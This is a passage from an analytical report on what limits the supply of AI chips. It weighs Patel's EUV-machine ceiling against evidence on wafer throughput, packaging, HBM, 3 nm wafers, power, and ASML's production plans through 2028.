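Patel expects fabs to still be using machines from 2020 in 2030, so it is reasonable to assume that the machines last ten years. In that time they would print chips for ten one-gigawatt data centres, which would cost $500 billion in total at today's prices. The machines would cost $120 million per gigawatt, or 0.24% of the price of each data centre, instead of the 2.4% that Patel's figures suggest. Servicing and upgrades would raise this somewhat.

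So the contrast is even greater than Patel describes. As with Ajinomoto's film, the price of EUV machines hardly affects the price of the final product, but that isn't evidence that the machines are scarce.

### Why a machine rated at 220 wafers an hour might average 75

The trade journalist Paul van Gerven reports that ASML's current standard machine, the NXE:3800E, can process more than 220 wafers an hour. ASML's *Statutory Interim Report 2025* (2025) says the company had upgraded many installed machines to that speed and was shipping new ones at full specification. Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is about a third of that speed.

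In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiWiki forum thread about the interview, user nl noticed the gap and suggested that ASML's ratings would put the ceiling at 400 to 500 gigawatts. Direct scaling gives slightly more, with 440 gigawatts at the 165 wafers an hour that nl quotes for the previous model and almost 590 at 220. Patel has a good reason to use a number below the rating, but perhaps not one as low as 75 wafers an hour.

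One reason is the dose, the light energy that falls on each square centimetre of resist. ASML's *TWINSCAN NXE:3800E* states the machine's speed at a dose of 30 millijoules. Chipmakers often use a higher dose for the finest patterns, because with too little light, random variation in where it lands makes the edges of the features rough. At a higher dose, the machine has to scan more slowly.

ASML promised that an older model, the NXE:3400C, would process at least 170 wafers an hour at a dose of 20 millijoules and 135 at 30. Raising the dose by half therefore added only about a quarter to the time per wafer, because moving and aligning the wafer takes the same time at any dose. Doubling the dose from 30 to 60 millijoules can at most double the time per wafer, so an NXE:3800E should still process at least 110 wafers an hour at 60. The dose would have to reach at least 88 millijoules to cut throughput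 to 75 wafers an hour on its own.

Many machines are also older and slower. According to ASML, the first model for volume production, the NXE:3400B, had a target of 125 wafers an hour at only 20 millijoules, in tests with 96 exposures per wafer. Van Gerven gives 160 wafers an hour at 30 millijoules for the NXE:3600D, the model just before the current one.

The rest of the gap comes from time when the machine isn't exposing product wafers. Fabs stop machines for cleaning, repairs and calibration, and machines sometimes wait for wafers or print test patterns. AnandTech's *EUV Wafers Processed and TwinScan Machine Uptime* reported that in 2019 EUV machines were available about 75% of the time, or 85% excluding time spent on upgrades. Patel's 90% is higher than both figures, but machines may have become more reliable since.

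Evidence from real fabs is patchy. Van Es, presenting ASML's results, said a customer had exposed more than 3,000 wafers in a day on an NXE:3600D. That averages more than 125 an hour, but it was a record, so it isn't a good guide to throughput in an ordinary week. The newer High-NA machine is rated at 175 wafers an hour, according to Malik's *The Future Of EUV*, but TrendForce reported in September 2026 that it had reached 135.

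An ASML planning rule from 2018 is more useful because it was meant for ordinary production. According to Live in the Future, the rule was that one machine could support 45,000 wafers a month for a single layer. That is 540,000 passes a year, close to Patel's 591,300, but for the much slower machines of 2018. The rule implies an average of 62 wafers an hour, day and night, about half of the 125 that ASML was aiming for at the time. If fabs still get half of the rated speed, an NXE:3800E averages 110 wafers an hour and makes about 960,000 passes a year, so a gigawatt would need 2.1 machines.

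The lowest estimate of EUV machine speed comes from Frederick Chen's *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026* (2026). SK hynix disclosed an order worth nearly 12 trillion won (about $8 billion), which would buy about 40 EUV machines. Chen assumed that SK hynix would use 20 of them to make an extra 100,000 DRAM wafers a month, with five EUV layers each. Each machine would then need to make only 25,000 passes a month, or 43 an hour at 80% uptime. Chen reasoned that a company wouldn't buy many more machines than it needed, so real speeds must be below about 50 wafers an hour.

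The weak point is the assumption that all 20 machines are for those 100,000 wafers. TrendForce says the order runs until December 2027 and also covers installation and upgrades, and SK hynix may be buying ahead of further expansion. If only 10 of the machines were for those wafers, the same method would give 87 an hour.

Patel's 75 therefore seems believable for the mix of old and new machines in fabs today, but too low for 2030. More than 400 of his 700 machines would have shipped in 2026 or later, when even the standard model was rated at 220 or more. Patel said he was ignoring speed improvements to keep the arithmetic simple, but they can be large. ASML (2025) told investors that its customers would add about 30% more EUV capacity in 2025 than in 2024 with roughly the same number of new machines, because each machine did more. ASML's brighter light source could raise the rating to about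 330 by 2030, according to KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030*.

### How far the answer can move

Each row below changes one of Patel's assumptions and keeps the others, including the 700 machines. The last column compares the computing power of a year's chips with that under his original assumptions.

| Change | Machines per gigawatt | Gigawatts a year | Computing power |
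|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 207 | 1 |
| 50 wafers an hour, 80% uptime | 5.7 | 123 | 0.6 |
| 110 wafers an hour, day and night | 2.1 | 337 | 1.6 |
| 220 wafers an hour, 90% uptime | 1.2 | 607 | 2.9 |
| 25 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer | 3.8 | 182 | 0.9 |
| Twice as many working chips per 3 nm wafer | 2.5 | 285 | 1.4 |
| Twice the computing per watt | 3.4 | 207 | 2 |

Machine speed makes the most difference because it applies to every pass. If better yield at TSMC doubled the number of working chips per 3 nm wafer, the number of machines needed would fall by only 27%, because memory accounts for about two-fifths of the passes and would still need as many as before.

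When an estimate combines several assumptions, the errors in them multiply. The figures in Fernandovd's post imply only 0.43 machines per gigawatt, about an eighth of Patel's number. Fernandovd assumes 700,000 passes per gigawatt and 1.64 million passes per machine each year, while Patel assumes 2 million and 591,300. Each assumption differs by a factor of about 2.8, and together they account for the roughly eightfold gap.

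The estimate in *Terafab* is probably too low. It assumes machines run at their full rated speed of 220 wafers an hour, and it counts a gigawatt of Blackwell racks with no allowance for cooling. It also leaves only 280,000 passes for memory, processors and networking together, a third of what Patel's memory wafers need, without showing a calculation. However, the estimate was meant to test Elon Musk's proposal to build a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing a year. A low estimate is the cautious choice for that purpose, and even at 0.43 machines per gigawatt, Musk would need about 430 machines, more than the roughly 330 that existed at the end of 2025.

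Gigawatts are also a poor measure of how much computing capacity EUV machines provide. When Nvidia raises a GPU's power from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, fewer GPUs fit in a gigawatt, so each gigawatt needs fewer EUV machines. But the same wafers still produce the same number of GPUs. If those GPUs ran 10% faster, computing capacity would rise by 10%, while total power use would rise by as much as 28%.

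Better performance per watt can raise the useful work from each EUV machine's chips without changing how many gigawatts they draw, so a limit on gigawatts is a much looser limit on computing. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, found that early Rubin racks did 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell racks when running the language model DeepSeek R1. The test covered only one model on engineering samples, and the gain may be smaller for other work. If it were typical, 200 gigawatts of Rubin chips would do as much work as 1,080 gigawatts of Blackwell chips.

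### What the figures imply for 2026

Patel expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. The chips for that capacity would occupy 70 EUV machines at 3.5 machines per gigawatt, or 42 at 2.1. Patel counts 250 to 300 EUV machines, so 70 would be 23 to 28% of the total.

Both numbers are approximate. They exclude data centres in other countries and are calculated as if every new chip were a Rubin. Chiam and colleagues expect Nvidia to ship more Blackwell than Rubin GPUs in 2026, and Blackwell's 5 nm-family wafers need fewer EUV passes each. Some of the chips installed in 2026 were also fabricated in 2025.

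AI's share of 3 nm production is much larger than its share of EUV machines, because the machines also print 2 nm, 5 nm and memory wafers, many of them for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. Twenty gigawatts of Rubin chips would take 1.1 million 3 nm wafers, while Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 1.4 million worldwide in 2025. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

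Chiam and colleagues say that TSMC has run out of cleanroom space, the dust-free floor area where it installs its machines, so it would have nowhere to put an extra EUV machine until it finishes more buildings. Strictly speaking, then, EUV machines are not yet the bottleneck for AI chips. Patel himself expects EUV to become the limit only in 2028 or 2029.

AI companies could also outbid other users of the existing machines. Patel thinks they have little capacity left to gain this way, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK hynix. Judging by his own numbers, about three-quarters of the machines still serve other purposes, but moving them to AI would be slow because many are in memory fabs or on production lines for other processes. Diverting a quarter of the 3 nm wafers that smartphones will use in 2026 would yield only about two gigawatts of Rubin chips.

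The scarcest input limits output, but Patel's ceiling is based only on EUV machines and omits other inputs, including packaging and electricity. It also omits DUV machines, even though by his own layer counts the 55,000 3 nm wafers for a gigawatt need about 2.75 million DUV passes, more than the EUV passes for all the logic and memory together.

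## Which part of the chain has limited AI chips since 2023

Packaging was the scarcest part of the chain from 2023 until early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory was the scarcest for the rest of 2025. In 2026 ordinary memory and 3 nm wafers ran short as well, mostly because chipmakers had too few buildings to put machines in. EUV machines have not yet limited the supply of AI chips.

### How Epoch AI estimates who uses the parts

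The companies don't publish how many wafers or memory stacks their AI chips use. Epoch AI estimated the numbers for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon in each quarter of 2024 and 2025, working backwards from chip sales:

1. It estimates how many chips of each type the four companies sold, mostly from their revenue.
2. It moves the parts back to the time when the factories used them, about ten weeks before the sale for finished logic wafers and eight weeks for packaging and HBM.
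3. It adds chips that used parts but don't appear in sales, such as unsold stock and chips that export rules kept from their buyers.
4. It converts chips into parts. For logic, the number of wafers is the number of chips divided by (chips per wafer × fraction of dies that work × fraction of packages that work).
5. It divides the result by an estimate of world supply. TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth in between.

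Nearly every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the answer and repeats this many times. The published figure is the median result. The spread of results shows how far known uncertainties could move the answer, but the simulation can't correct an input range that is wrong.

Epoch AI's methodology page gives the four designers' share of CoWoS packaging in 2025 as about 87%, while a shorter Epoch AI analysis gives more than 90%. The figures differ mainly because they use TSMC's capacity over different periods. The methodology page compares the packaging the designers used in 2025 with capacity in the same calendar year, about 644,000 wafers. The shorter analysis uses capacity from eight weeks earlier, which lowers the total to between 580,000 and 625,000 because TSMC was expanding so fast.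 If the designers used 560,000 wafers, that would be 87% of the first total but about 93% of 600,000. The two pages also treat unfinished stock differently, so this comparison is approximate.

Estimates for leading-edge logic (3 to 5 nm) also differ. The methodology page puts the four designers' share of the world's supply at about 10% in 2025, the shorter analysis at 12%, and Epoch AI's announcement of the data at 11%. The 10% and 12% figures both imply that the designers used 380,000 to 400,000 wafers, so they differ mostly in how many wafers they count as the world's supply.

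### Packaging until early 2025

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that the shortage was of CoWoS capacity rather than AI chips. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' needs, and he expected the shortage to last about a year and a half, until around March 2025.

His forecast was accurate. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. Their share then fell to 83% and stayed between 83% and 86% for the rest of the year.

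A high share doesn't prove a shortage, because hardly anyone except AI chip designers needs CoWoS. Their share would be high even if TSMC had capacity to spare. The fall after March 2025 is better evidence, because the designers used a smaller part of the total while making more chips.

TSMC ended this shortage by building more packaging lines. Monthly capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Packaging is much simpler than making the chips, and the wiring on an interposer is coarse enough to print without EUV.

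### HBM in 2025

The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's HBM in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. One reason for the increase was that each chip needed more HBM. Nvidia's H100 has 80 GB, while the B300, which made up most of the company's sales by the end of 2025, has 288 GB. The other reason was that the United States restricted HBM exports to China, which had been a large buyer, in December 2024. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks that month to Chinese customers stocking up before the rules took effect.

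The 97% is less certain than the annual figure of about 90%, because Epoch AI assigns much of Nvidia's year-end stock to that quarter. Some of the memory was in storage for later chips. But SK hynix and Micron had sold all the HBM they could make that year, and Epoch AI says customers reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the EUV machines.

Some of this scarce memory was in chips that were not being used. Nvidia had about 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, probably intended for China once the American government allowed the sales. Each has 141 GB of HBM, so together they contained as much as about 340,000 B300s.

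Spending on components more than doubled in a year, and HBM accounted for almost two-thirds of the increase:

| Component | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | $19.4 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | $3.9 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | $2.5 billion |
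| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | $30.1 billion |

Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of AI chip costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while logic's share stayed at 13% to 14%. Memory's late-2025 share could be as low as 54% or as high as 73% if the errors in the cost estimates all pushed it in the same direction.

### Why EUV was not the limit in 2025

Phones, PCs and other products used nearly 90% of leading-edge logic wafers in 2025. Apple alone spent $24 billion at TSMC that year, a fifth of TSMC's revenue, according to *Apple-TSMC* (Kundojjala, Wong and colleagues, 2026). If AI companies had run short of logic wafers, they could have offered TSMC more money for some of the wafers going to these other products. Phone makers can't easily match such an offer, because AI chips earn far more per wafer. Epoch AI therefore calls logic a "softer" constraint than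 packaging or HBM. AI companies were already buying almost all of the HBM, so they had few other buyers to outbid.

Making these AI wafers used little of the available EUV capacity. The 390,000 logic wafers need 10 to 20 EUV passes each, or about 4 to 8 million in total. By Patel's figures for machine speed and uptime, 7 to 13 of the 250 to 300 machines he counts could do that in a year. Memory would add to this, but he estimates that for Rubin it needs fewer passes than logic.

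Outbidding a phone maker for wafers takes time because TSMC can't turn a half-finished phone chip into a GPU, and its customers have contracts. A sudden increase in orders could still have run into a shortage of logic wafers for a few months, even with plenty of EUV machines.

Memory makers didn't lack EUV machines either. Patel says they stopped building fabs after losing money in 2023 and didn't start again until prices rose. A new fab takes about two years to build, so he expects little new space for machines before late 2027 or 2028.

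### AI's share of 3 nm wafers in 2026

In 2026 the main AI chips moved to TSMC's 3 nm process at about the same time. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60% of 3 nm wafer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, counting both accelerators and the processors and networking chips that surround them. Epoch AI's figure of 10 to 12% is not directly comparable, because it counts only accelerators, as a share of all 3 to 5 nm wafers.

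Epoch AI estimates that Apple alone used more 3 nm wafers in 2025 than all four AI designers together. AI companies have since outbid phone makers for these wafers, which is consistent with logic having been a soft constraint that they could ease by paying more. By 2027 they will have much less capacity left to win from other buyers, because only 14% of 3 nm wafers will go to anything other than AI.

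The 60% and 86% are forecasts that Chiam and colleagues made in March 2026 with a private model. TSMC doesn't publish AI's share of any process. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 68% of its revenue from high-performance computing and 21% from phones, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*. These figures are consistent with the forecasts but can't confirm them, because high-performance computing also includes chips for PCs and ordinary servers.

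TSMC was slow to prepare for the AI boom. Its yearly investment didn't pass its earlier peak until 2025, more than two years after the boom began. In March, Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to run its 3 nm lines above their nominal capacity in the second half of 2026 and to move some steps to other fabs. In June, Creative Strategies' *The GPU Tsunami* gave a ballpark estimate that demand for leading-edge wafers was 110 to 120% of capacity, which would mean that 9 to 17% of demand went unmet.

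### Why HBM takes so much silicon

Micron said in 2024 that HBM needed about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, and Chiam and colleagues expect the ratio to approach four to one with HBM4.

Part of the reason is that the dies in a stack connect through thousands of tiny vertical wires, called through-silicon vias, which take up space that could otherwise store data. HBM also needs more circuitry for moving data in and out.

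Stacking causes further losses, because one failure can ruin the whole stack. If each of twelve dies had a 98% chance of surviving (an invented figure), only 78% of stacks would work. If HBM dies were twice as large as ordinary ones for the same number of bits, and a third of them were lost in production, each usable bit would take 2 ÷ ⅔ = 3 times as much wafer area.

Designers accept this because HBM is much faster. An HBM4 stack has 2,048 data connections, each carrying about 10 billion bits a second, or roughly 2,500 gigabytes a second in total. Patel estimates that ordinary DRAM along the same length of chip edge could deliver only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. A GPU with ordinary DRAM would spend most of its time waiting for data. Patel thinks that AI companies could sell a slower service at a much lower price, but that few customers would want it.

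### Memory prices, phones and PCs

Figures from Chiam and colleagues imply that HBM makes up about 9% of the DRAM bits that customers want in 2026. Because HBM takes three to four times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, meeting that demand would require 22 to 28% of DRAM wafers. Servers are also using more ordinary DRAM, so phone and PC makers have to compete for what is left.

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026), which expected another 20% in the fourth. The three increases together would triple the price in nine months. In TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint reports that DRAM revenue in the third quarter was 369% higher than a year earlier, while shipments grew by only about 4%. The average price must therefore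 have risen to about 4.5 times its level a year earlier, though part of the increase comes from selling more HBM, which costs more per bit.

Patel estimated in March that more expensive memory and storage added about $150 to the cost of making an iPhone, and that buyers would pay about $250 more. DRAM contract prices have more than doubled since then, so his estimate is now too low unless Apple's contracts protect the company from the increase. Higher memory prices affect cheap phones more, because memory is a larger part of their cost and their makers have less profit to absorb the increase.

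It is less clear how far phone sales will fall. Patel expected them to drop from 1.1 billion to perhaps 800 million in 2026 (27%). But Chiam and colleagues, writing for his firm the same month, gave a 10 to 15% fall in consumer devices as their main forecast. Patel's starting figure also seems low, since the research firm IDC counted about 1.25 billion phones in 2025.

A 25% fall in consumer shipments of phones and PCs would free enough wafers to raise the supply of HBM, the memory used with AI chips, by only 20 to 27%. Chiam and colleagues calculate that the fall would release nearly 80% as many bits of ordinary DRAM as the year's demand for HBM, but the same wafers would yield only a third to a quarter as many bits of HBM. Memory makers would also need more stacking equipment.

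Memory makers also have less reason to switch to HBM than they did in 2025, because ordinary DRAM has become so expensive that it can be at least as profitable. AI chip designers will therefore have to pay more for HBM. TrendForce expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). At that price, the 288 GB in one Rubin GPU would cost about $6,900 to $12,700. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the components of an H200 cost $3,480.

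Some forecasts of memory spending may be too high. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) predicts that DRAM and flash storage will take 47% of the large cloud companies' investment in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total investment grows by 50%. That would leave about 9% less money in 2027 for everything else, including processors and buildings, even though TSMC plans to make more AI chips that year.

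### Electricity and data-centre sites

Some people in the industry think electricity limits AI before chips do. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in late 2025 that his problem was a lack of finished buildings with power, not the supply of chips, and that he might have chips in stock that he couldn't plug in. In December 2025 PJM, the largest American grid operator, secured about 6.6 gigawatts less generating capacity than it needed to meet its reliability target for the year starting in June 2027.

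Signs of the same problem appeared in 2026. Patel said in March that construction delays had kept some cloud companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and Google, from delivering all the computing they had promised. Only three companies make the large, efficient gas turbines that power plant operators prefer. Elon Musk has said that orders for a critical turbine blade extend beyond 2030.

Patel replies that data centres are much quicker to build than fabs. A fab takes two to three years, and paying more can't get a new one finished by next year. A data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has built some in eight months. He also thinks buyers can get around a power shortage by spending more on aircraft or ship engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries. He estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of running an H100 only from $1.40 to about $1.50 an hour.

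He argues convincingly about cost, but less so about time. A building finished in eight months is no use if it must wait five years for a grid connection, which is why he expects about half of new capacity to generate its own power by 2030. He also admits that workers are scarce. OpenAI's 1.2-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, had about 5,000 workers, and at that rate, building 100 gigawatts at once would require more than 400,000.

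Patel's largest source of extra power would also run out quickly. He says that batteries and backup plants could cover the few hours of peak demand each year, freeing about 20% of the American grid, or 200 gigawatts, for data centres. If the world ever made as many chips as his EUV ceiling allows, the new chips would use up this one-off gain in a year.

Nadella and Patel can both be right, because chips can be shipped anywhere but power has to be available where the data centre is. Microsoft may lack buildings for its chips while another company is short of chips. If power were already the limit worldwide, chips would pile up and orders to TSMC would weaken. But in October 2026 TSMC still saw more demand than it could meet, even after checking on its customers' data centres.

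### The shortages in late 2026

Packaging is still tight but improving. TSMC's shortfall in CoWoS packaging should narrow from about 20% at the start of 2026 to 10% at the end, according to TrendForce figures in TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity*. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that TSMC told investors in October that demand was strong and that it would ensure enough capacity. Customers also have alternatives, including Amkor, SPIL and Intel's EMIB packaging method. Part of the improvement comes from the shortage of logic wafers, since TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines for dies it can't make.

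New fabs will increase the supply of 3 nm wafers, but not soon. TSMC has nearly 25 construction projects under way, according to 张. Its second Arizona fab should start production in the third quarter of 2027, and another 3 nm fab in Tainan, Taiwan, should follow in the first half of 2028.

Slower growth in DRAM prices doesn't mean the shortage is ending. Nearly half of purchases are under long-term contracts with price caps, and PC and phone makers can't afford much more, according to 聯合新聞網's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. TrendForce still expects prices to rise in the first half of 2027. PC makers are buying ahead because they expect shortages next year, according to MegaObzor's *Дефицит оперативной памяти будет сохранен до конца 2026 года*.

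*DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) cites industry sources who expect DRAM supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30 to 50% for two or three quarters. The forecast probably refers to what some customers will receive after the makers have served their server and AI customers, because TrendForce says total output is growing.

| Input | State in late 2026 | When more should arrive |
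|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | About 10% short, improving | Already expanding |
| HBM and other DRAM | Severe shortage | Late 2027 or 2028, with new fabs |
| 3 nm logic wafers | Demand above capacity | Late 2027 and 2028 |
| EUV machines | Not yet the limit, though ASML may fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 | Depends on ASML and its suppliers |
| Power and sites | Delays at some companies | Varies by site |

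It is unclear whether memory or logic is now in shorter supply. In March, Chiam and colleagues called 3 nm wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. But in October, IT之家 relayed a report that Nvidia might cut the memory stacks in its next chip, Rubin Ultra, from twelve layers to eight. That would give each GPU a third less memory and allow the same supply of DRAM to go into 50% more GPUs.

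Those extra GPUs would also need 50% more logic dies, so the plan suggests that Nvidia expects memory to run out first. But Nvidia might make the change to save money, even if it could get all the memory it wanted. Although memory in eight-layer stacks would cost 10 to 20% more per bit, each GPU would have so much less of it that its total memory cost would fall by 20 to 27%.

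## Whether the supply of EUV capacity can grow faster or be worked around

ASML plans to ship about 65 standard (low-NA) EUV machines in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, and to add 30% to its capacity in 2027. It still expects to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028. Chipmakers that can't buy enough machines can get more wafers out of the ones they have, or make chips that need fewer EUV passes. Of these options, faster machines will probably add the most capacity before 2030.

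### ASML's plans and the 200-gigawatt ceiling

In April, ASML (2026) expected to make at least 60 low-NA machines in 2026 and at least 80 in 2027. In July, ASML (2026) raised the 2026 figure to about 65, planned 30% more for 2027 and began to study another 30% for 2028. Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) calculates that this would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028. By October, ASML was considering perhaps a dozen more for 2028, according to Khaleej Times' *ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand* (2026).

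| Year | Patel, March | ASML, April | ASML, July | ASML, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 70 | at least 60 | about 65 | about 65 |
| 2027 | 80 | at least 80 | about 85 | about 85 |
| 2028 | – | – | about 110 | 110 to 122 |
| 2030 | just over 100 | – | – | – |

ASML's figures exclude High-NA machines, of which it sells only a few a year. Patel didn't say whether his include them.

In July, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said the company's planned capacity would be enough, though demand was still changing. But in October he said that planned supply for 2027 and 2028 "will not fully meet the demand" (RTTNews, *ASML Q3 Profit Surges, Lifts FY26 Outlook*, 2026). ASML hasn't published the size of the gap.

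Some of the demand may not last, because a chipmaker that fears a shortage has a reason to order too many machines, just as TSMC's customers have a reason to order too many wafers. ASML now asks for down payments that its finance chief, Roger Dassen, called "enough to hurt" a customer that cancels. It is also holding off on taking orders for 2029 and 2030 so that early buyers don't claim all the machines.

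TSMC, ASML's largest customer, said in July that it didn't expect a lack of equipment to constrain its expansion. This was before ASML's warning, but both statements could be true if other customers can't get enough machines. Memory makers are the most likely to face a shortage because they are expanding fastest. ASML expects its machine sales to them to grow by 75% in 2026.

ASML should reach 110 EUV machines a year in 2028, whereas Patel expected slightly over 100 by 2030. This faster growth raises his ceiling of 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year only modestly, because more than half of the machines that will be running in 2030 are already installed or due by the end of 2027. The table starts from 275 installed machines, the middle of his range, and uses his figure of 3.5 machines per gigawatt.

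| Production after 2027 | Machines at the end of 2030 | Gigawatts a year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's March forecast | about 700 | 200 |
| 110 a year | 755 | 216 |
| 122 a year | 791 | 226 |
| 110 in 2028, then 30% growth each year | 864 | 247 |

Even the last row, in which ASML makes 186 machines in 2030, raises the ceiling by less than a quarter.

### The shortage ASML predicted in 2022

ASML warned of an earlier shortage in March 2022, when Peter Wennink, then its chief executive, told the Financial Times that there would be too few machines for the next two years. He said capacity had to rise by "significantly more than 50 per cent", according to the copy of the article in The Hamden Journal. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, called the shortage a constraint on his company's plans and sent manufacturing experts to help ASML. But he said there was time to fix it, because a new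 fab takes two years to build before the machines go in.

ASML set a target for capacity, not sales, of 90 EUV and 600 DUV machines a year by 2025 or 2026. *ASML Dilemma* (Patel, Koch and Graphein, 2023), which gave the date as 2025, called the target lofty. ASML shipped 44 low-NA EUV machines in 2025, about half the EUV target, and the 65 planned for 2026 would still be 28% below it.

ASML hasn't attributed the difference to any one cause, but the evidence suggests that weak orders mattered more than trouble making the machines. PC sales slumped in 2022, and memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. In July 2025, according to The Edge Singapore, Fouquet withdrew his forecast that sales would grow in 2026, blaming trade disputes and global tensions. Three months later ASML (2025) promised only that 2026 sales wouldn't fall below those of 2025. EUV orders in that quarter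 were the highest in seven quarters, so they had been lower for at least a year and a half.

In January 2026 ASML's managers said that the year's EUV shipments depended mainly on how quickly customers finished their new fabs, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). Later that year, ASML raised its planned output from 44 machines to 65 without opening a new factory. This is the strongest evidence that it had spare capacity in 2025.

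The episode is a reason to doubt forecasts of shortages several years ahead, including the present ones. It also helps explain why ASML is careful about expanding capacity. If the company and its suppliers had hired and built for 90 machines a year, about half of that capacity would have been idle in 2025. ASML made the opposite mistake with DUV immersion machines: it prepared for much lower demand in 2026, then had to speed production up again when orders returned.

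### Why production grows slowly

ASML has little space to build more machines until 2029. Fouquet said in July that both 30% increases would come from its existing clean rooms, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). *AI demand for chipmaking tools may outpace supply in next 2 years* (Jacob, 2026) reports that ASML has started building a second campus in the Netherlands, but the first phase won't be ready until 2029. Until then, ASML can raise output mainly by assembling each machine faster.

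With a fixed number of assembly bays, ASML's output depends on how long each machine occupies a bay. Cutting that time by a quarter raises output by a third. To go from 65 machines a year to 110 this way alone, ASML would have to cut the time by about 40%. It can also rearrange its clean rooms to fit more bays, but each further gain will be harder to achieve.

ASML's suppliers have to expand too, and some need longer than ASML does. In 2022 ASML had about 700 suppliers of product parts, and Wennink considered 200 of them critical. He said that to make more optics, ZEISS would have to get permits, build a factory and clean rooms, order equipment, hire people, and then spend more than 12 months making each set. At ten mirrors per machine, not counting the collector, ZEISS needed to supply about 440 mirrors for 2025's machines and would need to supply 1,100 for 2028's.

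Patel adds that the work needs specialists who take a long time to train. He guesses that fewer than a thousand people at ZEISS work on EUV optics. That is probably too low, since ZEISS's chip division employs several thousand people, but his point about training doesn't depend on the number.

He also thinks each company in the chain expects less growth than its customers do. He says OpenAI and Anthropic know they need X amount of computing, Nvidia prepares for X − 1, and companies further down the chain prepare for even less, in some cases only half of X. By the time the makers of mirrors and lasers believe in the demand, it is too late to meet it. Few of them, he says, expect the world to want 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year.

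These companies also lose less by building too little than by building too much. Building too little usually only delays sales, because customers have nowhere else to go, while building too much leaves suppliers paying for empty factories. Nick Rossolillo, an ASML investor quoted by NDTV Profit, said that "staying capacity constrained protects the business" and expects orders to weaken around 2028 and 2029, after customers finish several new plants. AI developers, however, lose more when suppliers build too little, since a missing machine could hold up data centre spending worth far more than the machine's price.

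ASML has begun to charge more for its scarce machines. Dassen said in October that it had finished price talks with its main customers, and that the changes would have some effect in 2027 and their full effect from 2028. This weakens Patel's description of ASML as one of the most generous companies in the world. Higher prices could pay for expansion at its suppliers, but they can't shorten the time it takes to make a mirror.

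Patel and Fouquet disagree about ZEISS. In March Patel said that ZEISS hadn't tried to expand production, and he treated the optics as one of the main reasons ASML couldn't grow faster. In October Fouquet told investors that ASML's suppliers, including ZEISS, were not the limiting factor. Fouquet knows ZEISS's output far better than an outside analyst can, but he has an interest in reassuring investors.

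Fouquet and Patel may be talking about different quantities. Fouquet was talking about plans for 110 to 122 machines a year, while Patel thinks the world needs "a couple hundred". If ZEISS prepared for the 90 machines a year that ASML once planned, it would have had spare capacity in 2025 and 2026. ASML's plans for 2028 would use up that spare capacity, so ZEISS could limit EUV production later in the decade even if it doesn't now.

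### Faster machines and upgrades

ASML can also add capacity by making each machine faster. It raised the speed of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour in 2026. The next model, the NXE:3800F, is due in early 2027 and should process 260. ASML will stop making an older, slower model once it has used up ZEISS's remaining optics for that model. Dassen said that, because of this change in models, ASML's 2027 shipments will include 30% more machines than its 2026 shipments but provide about 45% more wafer capacity.

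Early in 2026 ASML demonstrated a 1,000-watt light source, about twice as powerful as current ones by Patel's figure. The company expects it to raise the standard machine's output to 330 wafers an hour by 2031. That is only 43% more than today's machine produces, because a brighter source doesn't shorten the time spent loading, moving and aligning wafers.

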